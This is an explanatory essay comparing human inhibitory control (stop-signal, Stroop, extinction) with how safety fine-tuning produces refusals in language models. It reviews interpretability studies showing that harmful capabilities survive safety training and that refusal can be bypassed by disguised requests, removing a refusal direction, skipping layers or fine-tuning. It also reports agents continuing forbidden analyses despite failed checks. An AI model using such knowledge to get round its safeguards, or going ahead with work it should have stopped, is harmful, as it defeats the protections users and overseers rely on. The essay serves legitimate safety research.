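The stop-signal task measures how people cancel an action already under way. In the go/no-go task, whether to act depends on the item itself. A participant might press a key for the letter O and do nothing for the letter X, so only habit or haste would lead her to start a response to X. Verbruggen and Logan (2015), in *Evidence for capacity sharing when stopping*, apply the race model to both tasks, with the X starting the stop process. But the go/no-go task usually gives only the proportion of X's that people wrongly respond to, and no estimate of how long stopping takes.

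In the Stroop task, the participant names the colour a word is printed in. If the word "red" is printed in blue ink, she has to answer "blue" despite a strong habit of reading the word. She always gives some response, and an error usually means that she gave the wrong one, rather than that she failed to withhold one. Correct answers don't prove that she suppressed the word, because a stronger response to the colour would give the same result.

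Psychologists also distinguish reactive inhibition, which a signal triggers, from proactive inhibition, which a person prepares in advance. Someone who expects a stop signal may slow all her responses to give herself more time to stop. This improves her performance on stop trials, worsens it on the others, and makes the estimate of her stopping time less reliable. Verbruggen and colleagues therefore recommend telling participants not to wait and keeping stop signals rare. *Proactively Adjusting Stopping* found that the stop process also speeds up when stop signals are frequent. Bissett and colleagues had seen the same effect in their data, but it disappeared when they excluded participants whose data violated the independence assumption.

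### The parts of a refusal

Imagine that a user asks a model for a program that copies files between computers. The request seems ordinary until the user adds that the owners of the computers must not find out. The parts of the stop-signal task seem to have counterparts in this exchange:

| Stop-signal task | Possible counterpart in a refusal |
|---|---|
| Go process | The computation that leads to a helpful answer |
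| Stop signal | The content that makes the request harmful |
| Stop-signal delay | How late that content appears |
| Stop process | Whatever turns the recognition of harm into a refusal |
| Go process finishes first | The model recognises the harm but helps anyway |
| Trigger failure | The model never recognises the harm |
| Slowing down in case a signal comes | A general tendency to refuse, even when the request is harmless |

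Most of the rows that involve time match only superficially. A language model processes the entire request before it produces the first token of its answer, so even if the incriminating sentence comes last, the model has no answer under way to cancel. A sentence's position in the request may affect how much influence it has, but this isn't a delay in the sense of the race model.

In a language model, neither process has a finishing time that varies from one attempt to the next. To produce a token, the model passes the text through the same fixed sequence of layers, however easy or hard the request is. Information about harm might emerge in a late layer, with few layers left in which to affect the output. Hildebrandt and colleagues found that harmful and harmless instructions separate at different depths in different model families. But the model can't output any part of a helpful answer until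 the last layer has run. If a model refuses the same request six times in ten, the variation comes mainly from the random choice among likely tokens, not from one process finishing before the other.

Something closer to the original delay can occur once the model has begun to answer. The user may reveal the purpose of the program in a later message, or the model's own half-finished answer may make the harm obvious. The model could then stop, and a researcher could count the tokens it produced after the harm became clear. The comparison is still limited because an answer, unlike a key press, can be partly completed. The model could stop at any token, and the first half of a harmful answer might already be useful to the person who wanted it.

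Refusing also differs from stopping in its outcome. A person who stops successfully makes no response, but a model that refuses still produces one, and its words compete with those of a helpful answer. The Stroop task is a closer match in this respect, because long training makes one response likely while the goal requires another. The go/no-go task is closer in timing, because the item that calls for a response also contains the reason to withhold it.

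Only the race model's formula for trigger failures still applies, because it doesn't depend on timing. If a model helps with 10% of harmful requests because it fails to recognise the harm, and with 40% of the remaining requests despite recognising it, it helps with 46% in total. A developer who sees only the 46% doesn't know which failure to work on. Training the model to recognise disguised requests would help with the 10%, but the other 36% would require strengthening the link between recognising harm and refusing.

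Researchers separate the two failures in people by timing the responses that people fail to stop. That method has no obvious equivalent for models, but researchers can look inside a model for separate signals of harm and refusal, which they can't do as directly in a person. They could also compare disguised requests with openly harmful ones, much as psychologists use trials with no delay before the stop signal. If a model often helps with unmistakably harmful requests, the problem is probably something other than a failure to recognize harm.

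### Giving the tests to models

In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open-weight models written versions of 13 psychological tasks and compared the results with published data from people. In the Stroop task, a written label replaces the ink colour. In the go/no-go task, the model answers PRESS for one colour word and WITHHOLD for others.

| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
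| Stroop accuracy when word and colour agree | 97.6% | 92.6% |
| Stroop accuracy when they conflict | 92.5% | 55.5% |
| Conflict trials answered with the word itself | 4.2% | 37.6% |
| Go/no-go: responses when the rule was to withhold | 21.4% | 25.4% |

On the Stroop task, conflict lowered the models' accuracy by about 37 percentage points and people's by about 5. On the go/no-go task, the difference between models and people was too small to be reliable.

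Larger models did much better. Among the nine with at least 27 billion parameters (adjustable weights), conflict reduced performance by only about 4 points more than it did in people, a difference that could easily be zero. None of the nine pressed on any no-go trial. The averages therefore don't justify concluding that language models in general have weak inhibition, especially since the panel included no closed models.

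The written tasks also omit much of what makes the originals hard for people. A person errs on go/no-go trials partly because she has to respond quickly and her finger is ready to move. The models had no deadline and no prepared movement to stop, and they had to write a word in either case, "PRESS" or "WITHHOLD", so their version is closer to sorting words into two classes. Hou and colleagues did not test people on the written versions, so some of the difference between people and models remains unexplained. A small model that answers "red" to the word "red" may also have misunderstood which of the two words to report.

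Hou and colleagues then tested whether a model's scores on tasks from the same psychological category help predict one another. The cognitive control category contained Stroop, go/no-go and a third task that involves ignoring distractions. A model's scores on the other tasks in a category were not reliably better predictors than its scores on a random group of tasks of the same size. This doesn't prove that models lack a general capacity for inhibition, but it is a reason not to treat a good Stroop score as a measure of one.

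### Stopping in the middle of a task

An agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps with software tools, can encounter a reason to stop partway through. The signal to stop then arrives after work has begun, as it does in the stop-signal task but not in an ordinary refusal.

*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 97 tasks in industrial quality control. In one kind of task, the agent has to check that a measuring instrument is accurate enough before analysing its measurements. If the instrument fails the check, the agent should not continue the planned analysis. The benchmark pairs these cases with others in which the instrument passes at the same point in the same workflow, so an agent can't do well by always stopping.

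At these paired decisions, the agents were right 92% of the time when they should have continued and 19% of the time when they should have stopped or changed course. They wrongly continued 548 times. In 201 of these cases, the agent had reported the correct result of the check. In most of the others, it had a wrong result, had reported none, or had never run the check. The 201 cases resemble a restraint that fails, and these others resemble one that never starts, although an agent can calculate a number correctly without recognising that it means the agent should stop or change course.

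An agent that ran a forbidden analysis was scored as failing even if it left the result out of its report. Human experts reviewed a sample of the reports from 11 of the agents and estimated that these agents had acted on invalid evidence in 47% of the cases where they should have stopped. That is still high, but much lower than the rate implied by the execution scores.

Peng and colleagues also tried telling the agents that a justified stop counted as completing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6-astra then made the right decision in 79% of the cases that called for stopping, up from 23%. Its accuracy in cases that called for continuing fell from 82% to 67%. The instruction did more than make the agent stop more often. In a repeat of the experiment, the number of pairs in which it got both decisions right rose from about 2 to 10 out of 16. But the agent achieved some of the improvement by leaving undone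 work it should have done, much as a participant who waits for the stop signal stops more reliably but responds more slowly.

Since one sentence of permission made such a difference, GPT-6-astra evidently could stop at most of these points but had not been disposed to. With the same permission, DeepSeek-v4-pro's stopping stayed at 23%. In the repeat experiment, stating the rules for when an analysis is valid raised DeepSeek-v4-pro's accuracy on stopping by 25 points, to 44%, with almost no effect on its accuracy in continuing. Its errors may have come more from difficulty identifying when to stop than from a disposition to continue.

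### Reasoning when told not to

Instructions to hold back a habit also fail when the habit is useful. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models could answer without writing out any reasoning. Another model judged whether the visible text contained a step of inference, and five people who labelled a sample agreed with its judgments almost 99% of the time.

With their reasoning modes turned off or set to the minimum, the models still showed reasoning in 99.7% of answers to open-ended mathematics problems. Telling them to answer directly, without reasoning, reduced this to 62%. The same instruction reduced it from about 46% to 5% on multiple-choice questions, and from about 5% to nearly zero on yes-or-no questions. The form of the question mattered even when the problem stayed the same. When Lei and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice questions as yes-or-no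 questions, the share of one model's answers that contained reasoning fell from 87% to 37%.

The models may have needed the reasoning, although this looks like a strong habit escaping control. On open-ended problems, the strict instruction lowered accuracy by about 15 points across the five models whose reasoning mode could be switched off completely. When Lei and colleagues forced four models to begin with the answer, accuracy on these problems fell from 84% to 33%. Similarly, a person who moves her lips while doing a sum, after being asked not to, may be unable to do the sum any other way. Refusing a harmful request doesn't pose this difficulty, because a model can decline without writing the harmful answer. The result is therefore better evidence that instructions to suppress something can conflict with other goals than that models have weak inhibitory control.

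### Restraint from instructions and restraint from training

In *CogBattery* and *Thinking Inertia*, the prompt specifies what the model should hold back. In *DMAIC-Bench*, the reason to stop comes from the task's standards, which the model must have learned already or get from its instructions. These experiments test whether a model can apply a rule to its current work. But a safety-trained model refuses certain requests without any instruction in the prompt to do so, and usually against what the user has just asked.

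A model's score on tests of inhibition may not predict how reliably it refuses. A small model may confuse the word and the colour in a Stroop task and still refuse requests for malware reliably, because it has seen thousands of examples of such refusals. A larger model may follow a rule in its prompt perfectly, and the same tendency to follow its prompt may make it easier to talk out of refusing. None of the three experiments measured refusals of harmful requests. But because the models in *CogBattery* are open-weight, researchers could measure how often each one refuses such requests and check whether that is related to its inhibition score.

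The human tests share this limitation. Participants hold back because an experimenter told them to a few minutes earlier, and they have to keep that instruction in mind. A safety-trained refusal is more like the restraint of someone who has spent years learning not to swear in front of children. She doesn't need to remember an instruction, and she may no longer feel any urge to swear. We couldn't reliably judge from her stop-signal reaction time whether she still has that urge or what would make her start swearing again.

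## What safety fine-tuning changes inside a model

A language model is easier to examine than a person, because researchers can compare its weights before and after safety fine-tuning, switch off parts of it, and read its activations with probes. They can use these methods to test the first two premises of the comparison with inhibitory control, which are that the harmful competence survives safety training and that a separable process holds it back.

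### A counting model and its wrapper

Models are easiest to interpret when they are so simple that researchers know exactly what they can do. Jain and colleagues, who defined a capability by what a linear readout can recover, used two kinds of simple model. For one, they wrote a short program and compiled it directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. For the other, they trained a small transformer on strings of letters from an artificial grammar, with tasks such as counting how often a letter occurs. Most of their published numbers come from the trained models.

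In the main experiment, a model learned to count letters. In one version, 99.9% of the counting examples asked for the number of a's and only 0.1% asked for the number of b's. Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to count only b's, using data with a deliberately misleading cue. In some or all of the strings, the number of b's was exactly one more than the number of a's, so a model that could already count a's could get the right answer by adding one.

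Models with little earlier practice on b's relied on this cue and generally did well on new strings only when it was present. Their accuracy at counting a's soon collapsed. Deleting the wrapper, which consisted of between 5 and 15 neurons (the network's processing units), let the models count a's again and made them worse at counting b's. The old skill had therefore survived fine-tuning, although the outputs alone suggested it had been destroyed. Probes could also still read the number of a's from the intermediate layers, except in models with little practice on b's and a higher learning rate, which makes each training step change the weights more.

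Jain and colleagues retrained the models to count a's to test how quickly the skill returned. A control model that had learned to count b's but never a's needed about 4,500 steps to reach perfect accuracy. Models with plenty of earlier practice on b's needed 100 to 1,000 steps, which makes R, the number of steps needed to restore a skill divided by the number needed to teach it from scratch, roughly 0.02 to 0.22. Models with little earlier practice on b's, in which the wrapper was clearest, needed about 3,000 steps, for an R of about 0.67. In models of this second kind, deleting a few neurons restored the skill without retraining, even though relearning time alone would suggest that most of it was gone. Jain and colleagues write in their summary that capabilities return after "only a few gradient steps", but both groups needed at least 100.

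The researchers repeated the test with small models that write children's stories. These models first learned to include features such as a plot twist, then received one of several kinds of fine-tuning meant to stop the twists. The fairest comparison is between a model that had never seen a story with a twist and two fine-tuned models that started at the same rate, with twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps of retraining, the fine-tuned models' rates were 44% and 56%, against 31% for the model that had never seen twists. After 300 steps, they were 81% and 69%, against 44%. By 3,000 steps, the third model had caught up. The fine-tuned models recovered the skill faster than the third model learned it, but their recovery was gradual.

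### Writing where the old weights did not

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied something closer to refusal than counting b's instead of a's. They built artificial requests that combine a task with an object. Designing a bicycle and giving the history of a bomb are safe combinations, but designing a bomb is unsafe. They trained small models to answer the safe requests and give an empty reply to the unsafe ones, comparing supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization (DPO) and a simple form of unlearning. They then made similar measurements on Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

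A layer's weights form a matrix, a grid of numbers that turns one list of numbers into another. Jain and colleagues subtracted the matrix before safety fine-tuning from the matrix after it to get the change, ΔW. This change responded mainly to unsafe inputs, and its output lay largely in directions that the old matrix's output did not use (the null space of the old matrix's transpose).

Suppose, for example, that a layer receives two numbers, x for how much the request asks for technical instructions and y for how dangerous the object is. The old weights W, a matrix with rows (2, 1) and (0, 0), turn (x, y) into (2x + y, 0). The transpose of W, which swaps its rows and columns, has rows (2, 0) and (1, 0). The null space of a matrix is the set of vectors that it turns into zero. The transpose turns (0, 1) into (0, 0), so (0, 1) is in its null space, which means the second number in W's output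 is always zero.

Now suppose safety training adds a ΔW that turns (x, y) into (0, 3y).

| Request | Input | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design a bicycle | (3, 0) | (6, 0) | (6, 0) |
| Design a bomb | (3, 1) | (7, 0) | (7, 3) |
| Design a bomb, in disguise | (3, 0.1) | (6.1, 0) | (6.1, 0.3) |

A later layer can now produce a refusal whenever the second number is large. The first number is the same as before for every request, so the old result, 7, is still there next to the new 3, and ignoring the second number would restore the old model's behavior.

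The measurements are closer to the example, in which the layer adds a signal and leaves the old one in place, than to a layer that blanks out unsafe inputs. The abstract might suggest blanking out because it describes safety training as moving unsafe inputs into the null space of the weights. In the actual models, the separation was only approximate.

Jain and colleagues also changed the strength of ΔW. In the example, doubling ΔW would raise the 3 to 6 and leave the 7 unchanged. Increasing ΔW widened the gap between the model's activations for safe and unsafe requests. With supervised fine-tuning, the weakest of the three methods, increasing ΔW beyond its trained strength also made the model harder to trick, while it continued to perform well on safe requests.

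The input to the layer in the example, (3, 1), is also the same before and after training. A layer's weights affect only what comes after them, so if safety training changed only the late layers, the earlier layers would still compute the same things from the same text. Real fine-tuning adjusts all the layers a little, however, and Jain and colleagues examined the weights mainly in the last two blocks of layers, where safe and unsafe requests were furthest apart. We can therefore reasonably infer, but not be certain, that the information from earlier layers stays intact in a real model, as it does in the example.

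The bottom row of the table corresponds to disguised requests that succeeded. Their activations resembled those of safe requests, and ΔW barely affected them. This is equivalent to a trigger failure in the stop-signal task, because the process that should have led to a refusal never properly started.

### Toxic words after preference training

In an earlier study, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar bypass in a real but small language model. They used DPO to make GPT-2 medium less likely to continue a text with insults and obscenities, and concentrated on the model's MLP layers. Each neuron in these layers adds its own fixed vector, a list of numbers, to the running computation. The more active the neuron is, the more of its vector it adds. They found vectors that made obscene words more likely.

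DPO cut the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 but left the toxic vectors in place. The weights before and after training had a cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The neurons with toxic vectors had become less active because small changes throughout the network shifted its activations away from the patterns that trigger those neurons. When Lee and colleagues made these neurons easier to activate, the toxic output returned. They concluded that DPO had bypassed the capability without removing it.

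The part of this account that concerns particular neurons has not held up well. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) took four models that had not been trained with DPO and set only the toxic neurons to the activity they would have had after it. This reproduced 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect, depending on the model. The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. A little over half of the neurons moved the model away from toxicity and the others moved it closer, for a modest net reduction. The MLP vectors barely changed, so the conclusion that the capability survives is better supported than the explanation of how the model avoids using it.

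### One refusal direction or several

Toxicity is only a rough stand-in for refusal, because a model can stop swearing without refusing anything. Arditi and colleagues studied refusal directly in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). If we treat the activations at one layer as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, a direction is one way of moving that point. In each model they studied, the researchers found one direction that strongly influenced refusal. Removing it suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones.

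*Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang et al., 2025) reports that a refusal direction taken from one language used in safety training also works in others. This suggests that the direction represents more than the wording of English refusals.

Later studies have found that refusal involves more than a single direction. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed how further safety training changed the activations of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. One dominant direction predicted whether the model would refuse. Several smaller ones corresponded to features of the request, such as a fictional frame or an instruction to play a role, and some of these strengthened or weakened the dominant direction. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, describe cones of directions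 that affect refusal. Hildebrandt and colleagues' finding that nonlinear methods separate harmful from harmless instructions more cleanly also suggests that a single direction is an incomplete description.

The second premise depends less on the number of directions than on researchers' ability to change refusal by intervening on them. But if the features of a request affect the decision to refuse through several routes, refusal is less like a single switch than the 2024 result suggested, and it could fail for different reasons on different kinds of request.

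### The first few words

Safety training also affects the start of an answer more than the rest. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the probabilities that a safety-trained model and its counterpart without safety training gave to each successive token in a set of harmful answers. The probabilities differed greatly over the first few tokens but were close after that.

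Safety fine-tuning rarely shows a model how to turn back after it has started a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't normally begin to help with a crime and then refuse partway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never starts a harmful answer, so the training has little chance to penalise what would come next.

Qi and colleagues also fixed the opening words of answers from models without safety training. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of a set of harmful requests. When its answers had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For the base version of Gemma-7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Training on ordinary text had already taught these models how to continue a refusal, so safety training could achieve most of its effect by making a refusal's opening words more likely.

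Researchers can extend the effect deeper into the answer. Qi and colleagues did this by training a model on examples that start harmfully and then turn to a refusal, which kept its predictions different from the original model's for longer. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes current safety training as shallow. Its method trains a model to write an assessment of the request before it decides. The difference from the untrained model spreads over the assessment, peaks around the decision and fades afterward, so even this training mostly affects which course the answer takes.

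### Which layers carry refusal

The August 2026 study *Localizing Safety Alignment* looked for the weights responsible for refusals. It used two pairs of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models in each pair had the same design, but only one had gone through safety training. The researchers copied selected weights from the safety-trained model into the other and counted how many more requests that model then refused.

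For one pair, they collected 100 harmful requests that the safety-trained model refused and the other answered.

| Weights copied from the safety-trained model | Harmful requests refused, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| All attention layers | 8 |
| All MLP layers | 61 |
| MLP layers 8–11 only | 13 |
| Best set of six MLP blocks | 64 |

Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers process the information at each position. The MLP layers accounted for more of the refusal behaviour than the attention layers did. A search that added MLP layers in blocks of four picked layers 8–11 first in all six runs, across both pairs and three sets of requests.

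These layers are therefore the best place to start, but they are hardly where refusal is stored, since by themselves they restored only 13 refusals out of 100, and no more than 2 out of 30 in the other pair. The blocks' effects also depended on one another. In the first pair, adding the seventh and last block reduced the number of refusals from 64 to 61. Transferring all the MLP layers also transferred mistakes. The resulting model refused 33 of 100 harmless requests chosen because the safety-trained model wrongly refused them.

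Studies using other methods find changes at other depths. After supervised training, Pan and colleagues saw no sign of new directions in the first ten layers, and the greatest variety around layer 20. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) hypothesizes that late layers signal whether to refuse and the final layer acts on the signal. These results may be compatible, since copying weights shows where a change is enough to cause some refusals, while activations show where the decision has become visible. Together they fit a process that begins in the middle of the network and takes many layers to complete, which is hard to reconcile with a thin wrapper at the end.

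### Recognising harm without refusing

If refusal takes several steps, a model might recognise that a request is harmful and still comply. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for this by reading activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the end of the whole prompt, after the fixed markers that close the user's turn. Harmful requests tended to group together at the end of the instruction, whether or not the model then refused them. At the end of the prompt, requests grouped by whether the model refused or complied.

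This isn't conclusive, because a model that complied might have changed its assessment of the request between the two points. Zhao and colleagues therefore also asked models whether a harmless instruction could cause harm. They told the models to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't, so that recognising harm required an agreeable word instead of a refusing one. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No", even though the same push made models refuse harmless requests in ordinary use. So changing a model's activations can make it refuse a request without making it represent the request as harmful.

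Some disguised requests lowered the refusal signal but left much of the harmfulness signal in place. The harmfulness signal also stayed largely unchanged when researchers retrained models to accept harmful requests. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, by contrast, the model processed successful harmful requests as if they were safe. Models therefore seem capable of both failures that the stop-signal task distinguishes: not detecting the reason to stop, and detecting it but going ahead.

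*SafeDepth* (2026) offers more direct evidence that recognising a harmful request is not enough to make a model refuse it. Probes could detect a request's harmful intent from intermediate layers, before the model's behaviour was settled. When the researchers made a model skip a single later layer, a safe refusal became a harmful answer in six combinations of request and skipped layer. In one case, running a layer that the model would have skipped turned a harmful answer into a refusal. These are only a few cases, but skipping a layer can't add a capability, so the model must already have had whatever it needed to give the harmful answer.

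The signal of harm can persist in a model's activations while it is giving a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), a follow-up to the work on the first few tokens, inserts the marker that normally opens a model's turn into the middle of its reply and reads the activations there. It finds that harmful and harmless replies become easier to tell apart at this marker as the reply goes on. The signal is much weaker at the ordinary words of the reply, which may help explain why the model doesn't stop by itself.

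### What stays readable when the output is safe

In most of these studies, researchers can tell from a model's internal state that a request is harmful. If safety fine-tuning acted as a brake, we would also expect a refusing model to have at least begun working out the harmful answer, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

The counting models come closest to producing a response and then withholding it. Probes could read the number of a's from a model that no longer reported it, but a model that relied on the planted cue needed that number because it added one to it to get its answer. A model that declines to write malware does not similarly need the malware to produce its refusal. In the story models, which did not need to use a twist, probes could still detect information about twists in the intermediate layers. This shows that the models could still recognise twists, but not that they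 composed one and then held it back.

Lee and colleagues took 295 prompts that the original GPT-2 continued with one particular obscenity. To look for that word inside the model, they converted each layer's activations into predictions of the next word, as if that layer were the last. After DPO, the intermediate layers promoted the obscenity far less, so the model wasn't preparing the word and deleting it at the end. The weights that could produce it remained but were mostly inactive.

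Harmful actions by an agent can also be easier to detect from a model's middle layers than from its final layer. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) trained probes to recognise harmful runs by software agents. The best probe used layer 22 of 36 and scored 80.9, compared with 79.0 at the final layer. The gap is small, and these probes detect harm in a run given to the model as input, whether or not the model could have carried out that run itself.

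### Damaging one and sparing the other

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, report a double dissociation between refusing and giving harmful answers in models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They looked for weights that contribute to harmful answers but matter little for ordinary ones. Setting between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the weights to zero sharply reduced harmful answers, with limited damage to general performance.

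When the researchers also disabled refusal, the models often responded to harmful requests with incoherent text, so they hadn't just become more inclined to refuse. The same models could still recognise harmful requests and explain why they were dangerous. When the researchers damaged refusal instead, the ability to give harmful answers remained intact.

However, the dissociation is between refusing and producing harmful answers, not between refusing and knowing how to do harm. Fine-tuning the damaged models on harmful examples largely restored their answers, which suggests much of the knowledge had survived. The recovery wasn't complete, because some of the restored answers looked like harmful instructions but had no usable content.

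Orgad and colleagues found that removing weights tied to one kind of harmful output also reduced other kinds. Removing those tied to malware, for example, reduced hate speech and instructions for physical violence, although these draw on very different knowledge. All three may depend on a general readiness to produce prohibited material. If so, the experiment damaged something closer to a disposition than to the skill of writing malware. As a control, the researchers tried to remove factual knowledge in the same way, but couldn't separate it from other abilities.

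They also found that safety training changes more than the refusals. In models without safety training, they could not reduce harmful answers much without damaging general abilities. They then followed one model, OLMo-3-7B, through successive stages of training. Before DPO, most of the apparent separation between harmful answers and general abilities disappeared when they disabled refusal, but from DPO onward it remained. Safety training had apparently concentrated the production of harmful answers in fewer weights without removing the underlying knowledge, which is a deeper change than the word "wrapper" suggests.

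### Do the small models tell us about large ones?

Counting letters is a much narrower skill than writing malware, and it would be no surprise if fine-tuning affected the two differently.

Some findings hold across different models. Safe and unsafe requests form separate groups in both artificial models and Llama, and DPO barely changes the direction of the tested weights in models from GPT-2 up to 8 billion parameters. Orgad and colleagues found that the ability to give harmful answers is more separate from other abilities in larger models.

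The details of the mechanism generalize less well from small models to larger ones. Toxic neurons accounted for about 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, but only 3% in Yang and colleagues' version of the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B. The counting model's wrapper consisted of a few neurons, whereas the change in Llama was spread over all of its neurons. The small models are good evidence that a skill can survive training that hides it, but they don't reliably show where to look for it in a larger model.

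These experiments all used models smaller than the leading commercial ones, which also receive far more computation in the later stages of training. Jain and colleagues found that a higher learning rate left less of the old skill for probes to detect. Heavier training might erode more of a harmful capability, or it might only strengthen the signal to refuse.

### From a readable trace to a usable capability

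A probe can find information that a model never uses. Barez and colleagues, surveying the history of such work, urge researchers to consider carefully what they can conclude from the presence of information in a network. A model can represent that a request is about a bomb without containing the information needed to build one, and most of the probes described so far detect the first kind of information.

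Experiments that get the model to produce harmful answers provide better evidence. Before removing any harmful-answer weights, Orgad and colleagues got their models to answer harmful requests without training them on harmful examples. They scored the answers for specificity and relevance as well as willingness, so an empty agreement to help would have scored low. Together with the cases in *SafeDepth*, these results show that at least some harmful capabilities are usable as soon as refusal fails.

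An automatic classifier assigned the scores, and they don't establish that the instructions would work. These experiments also didn't include a model of the same size that had never learned the skill, so they give no value of R. That comparison exists for counting letters and writing twists. The case that harmful skills survive safety training in large models is that the skills appear without any relevant teaching. This is strong evidence that the skills were already there, but it doesn't help much in judging whether safety training had weakened them.

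### A brake or a different answer

Safety training may only make refusal more likely, without inhibiting anything. This account is compatible with everything above, and the results from Qi and colleagues fit it well. When a base model's response began with five words of a refusal, the model was almost as safe as a trained one. It had not been trained to refuse, but it continued the refusal the way refusals usually continue.

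A refusal direction is consistent with either a brake or a switch between two courses of action, since both would need some internal control that researchers could strengthen or weaken. Only a brake acts on a response that has already begun to form, and the intermediate layers of GPT-2 after DPO showed little sign of a partly formed obscenity. That evidence concerns single words in an old model, so researchers would need to look for partly formed harmful answers in larger models while those models are refusing.

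The influence also seems to run in both directions. When Orgad and colleagues removed the weights that support harmful answers, their models refused more often, including when asked a harmless question about money. The researchers infer that some of those weights normally hold refusal back. In Yang and colleagues' models, DPO made neurons that promote toxicity less active and neurons that oppose it more active. This competition is more like the one between reading a word and naming its colour in the Stroop task than the one between going and stopping.

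The second premise therefore holds in a weaker form. Something separable from the harmful competence affects whether a model refuses, but there is little evidence that it restrains an answer the model is already preparing. If it did, strain that weakened it would let the harmful answer through. If refusing and answering are instead competing responses, strain could favour either one, and the model might start refusing harmless requests rather than answering harmful ones.

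## Extinction: learned inhibition and the return of the old response

In the stop-signal task, a participant who cancels one key press still has to cancel the next. Safety training, by contrast, changes a model's weights, so its effect carries over into every later conversation. Extinction, a form of restraint that animals and people learn, is more like safety training in this respect. If food regularly follows the sound of a metronome, a dog comes to salivate at the sound. If the food then stops coming, the dog salivates less each time it hears the metronome, until the response disappears. Psychologists have argued for about a century over whether extinction destroys the original learning or leaves it in place and holds it back.

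### Four ways the response comes back

Pavlov (1927), in *Conditioned Reflexes*, describes a lecture demonstration in which he sounded a metronome for 30 seconds every two minutes without feeding the dog. On the last repetition, the dog took 13 seconds to start salivating and produced 3 drops. When Pavlov sounded the metronome again 23 minutes later, the dog started after 5 seconds and produced 6 drops. Psychologists call this return of the response over time spontaneous recovery.

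Renewal is the return of an extinguished response when the surroundings change. *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning* (Bouton, 2002) reviews the evidence, including an experiment by Crombag and Shaham in which rats pressed a lever for a mixture of heroin and cocaine. After 10 sessions the lever stopped delivering the drug, and the rats had 20 sessions of extinction, some rats in the original chamber and others in a different one. When the rats from the different chamber returned to the original one, they pressed about as often as they had at the start of extinction, although the lever still delivered nothing. More extinction doesn't seem to prevent renewal. Animals have shown it after more than 160 extinction trials, and in one study it was as strong after 100 trials as after 20.

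A response can also return when the animal experiences the original outcome without the cue, which psychologists call reinstatement. In *The erasure of reinstated fear*, Rescorla and Cunningham (1977) taught rats to fear a tone by pairing it with a shock, then extinguished the fear by playing the tone alone for four days. They measured fear by how much the tone interrupted the rats' lever pressing for food. Their measure was the ratio A/(A + B), where A is the number of presses during the tone and B the number in an equal period before it. A ratio of 0.5 means no fear, and 0 means the rat stopped pressing. In one group the ratio was about 0.09 after training and 0.44 after extinction. The rats then received four shocks without the tone, and the next day the ratio was 0.18. A rat that pressed 22 times before the tone would press about 17 times during it at a ratio of 0.44, and about 5 times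 at 0.18.

In rapid reacquisition, the cue and the outcome occur together again and the animal relearns the response faster than it would learn a new one. Bouton cites a 1992 study by Napier and colleagues of rabbits that had learned to blink at a signal. After extinction, they relearned the blink significantly faster than rabbits learned to blink at an unfamiliar signal. The unfamiliar signal provides the baseline, as a model that never learned the capability does in a relearning test.

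These results are good evidence that the original learning survives extinction, because most of the events that bring the response back could not have taught it. An animal can't learn that a cue predicts anything from a 23-minute wait or a change of chamber, and it can't learn to fear a tone from shocks given without the tone. Reacquisition does involve new training, so it has to be compared with learning about an unfamiliar cue.

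### One cue with two meanings

The best-known theory that extinction is unlearning, according to *The computational nature of memory modification*, is the Rescorla–Wagner model. In its simplest form, each trial changes the strength V of the association between cue and outcome by

ΔV = r(λ − V),

where r is a learning rate and λ is the strength that the outcome supports, which is 0 when the outcome no longer comes. If V starts at 1 and r is 0.2, ten extinction trials reduce V to about 0.11. The model records nothing about the cue except V, so a fully extinguished cue is the same as one the animal has never met. It therefore cannot explain why the old response returns, and most researchers now reject this part of it.

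Bouton proposes instead that extinction teaches the animal a second meaning for the cue and leaves the first in memory. Like an ambiguous word, the tone then means "shock" or "no shock" depending on the context, which includes the chamber, the animal's internal state and the time since training. The second meaning seems to depend more on context than the first. On this view, both renewal and spontaneous recovery happen because the animal fails to retrieve what it learned in extinction. In support of this, Brooks and colleagues found that a brief extra cue presented during extinction reduced both effects when they presented it again just before the test as a reminder.

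*Robust renewal after extinction of remotely acquired Pavlovian conditioning*, a recent paper by Charles, Moriarty and colleagues, shows how specific this learning is. Rats learned to fear a tone in one chamber and went through extinction in another. On the first test trial, 30 of 32 rats froze more in the original chamber than in the extinction chamber. In a second experiment, 29 of 32 froze more in a neutral third chamber than in the extinction chamber, so leaving the place of extinction was enough to bring the fear back. The first set of rats also learned to fear a new sound, and they feared it equally in the original and extinction chambers, so the extinction chamber had not come to signal safety in general. It seems to have signalled only that the original tone was harmless there.

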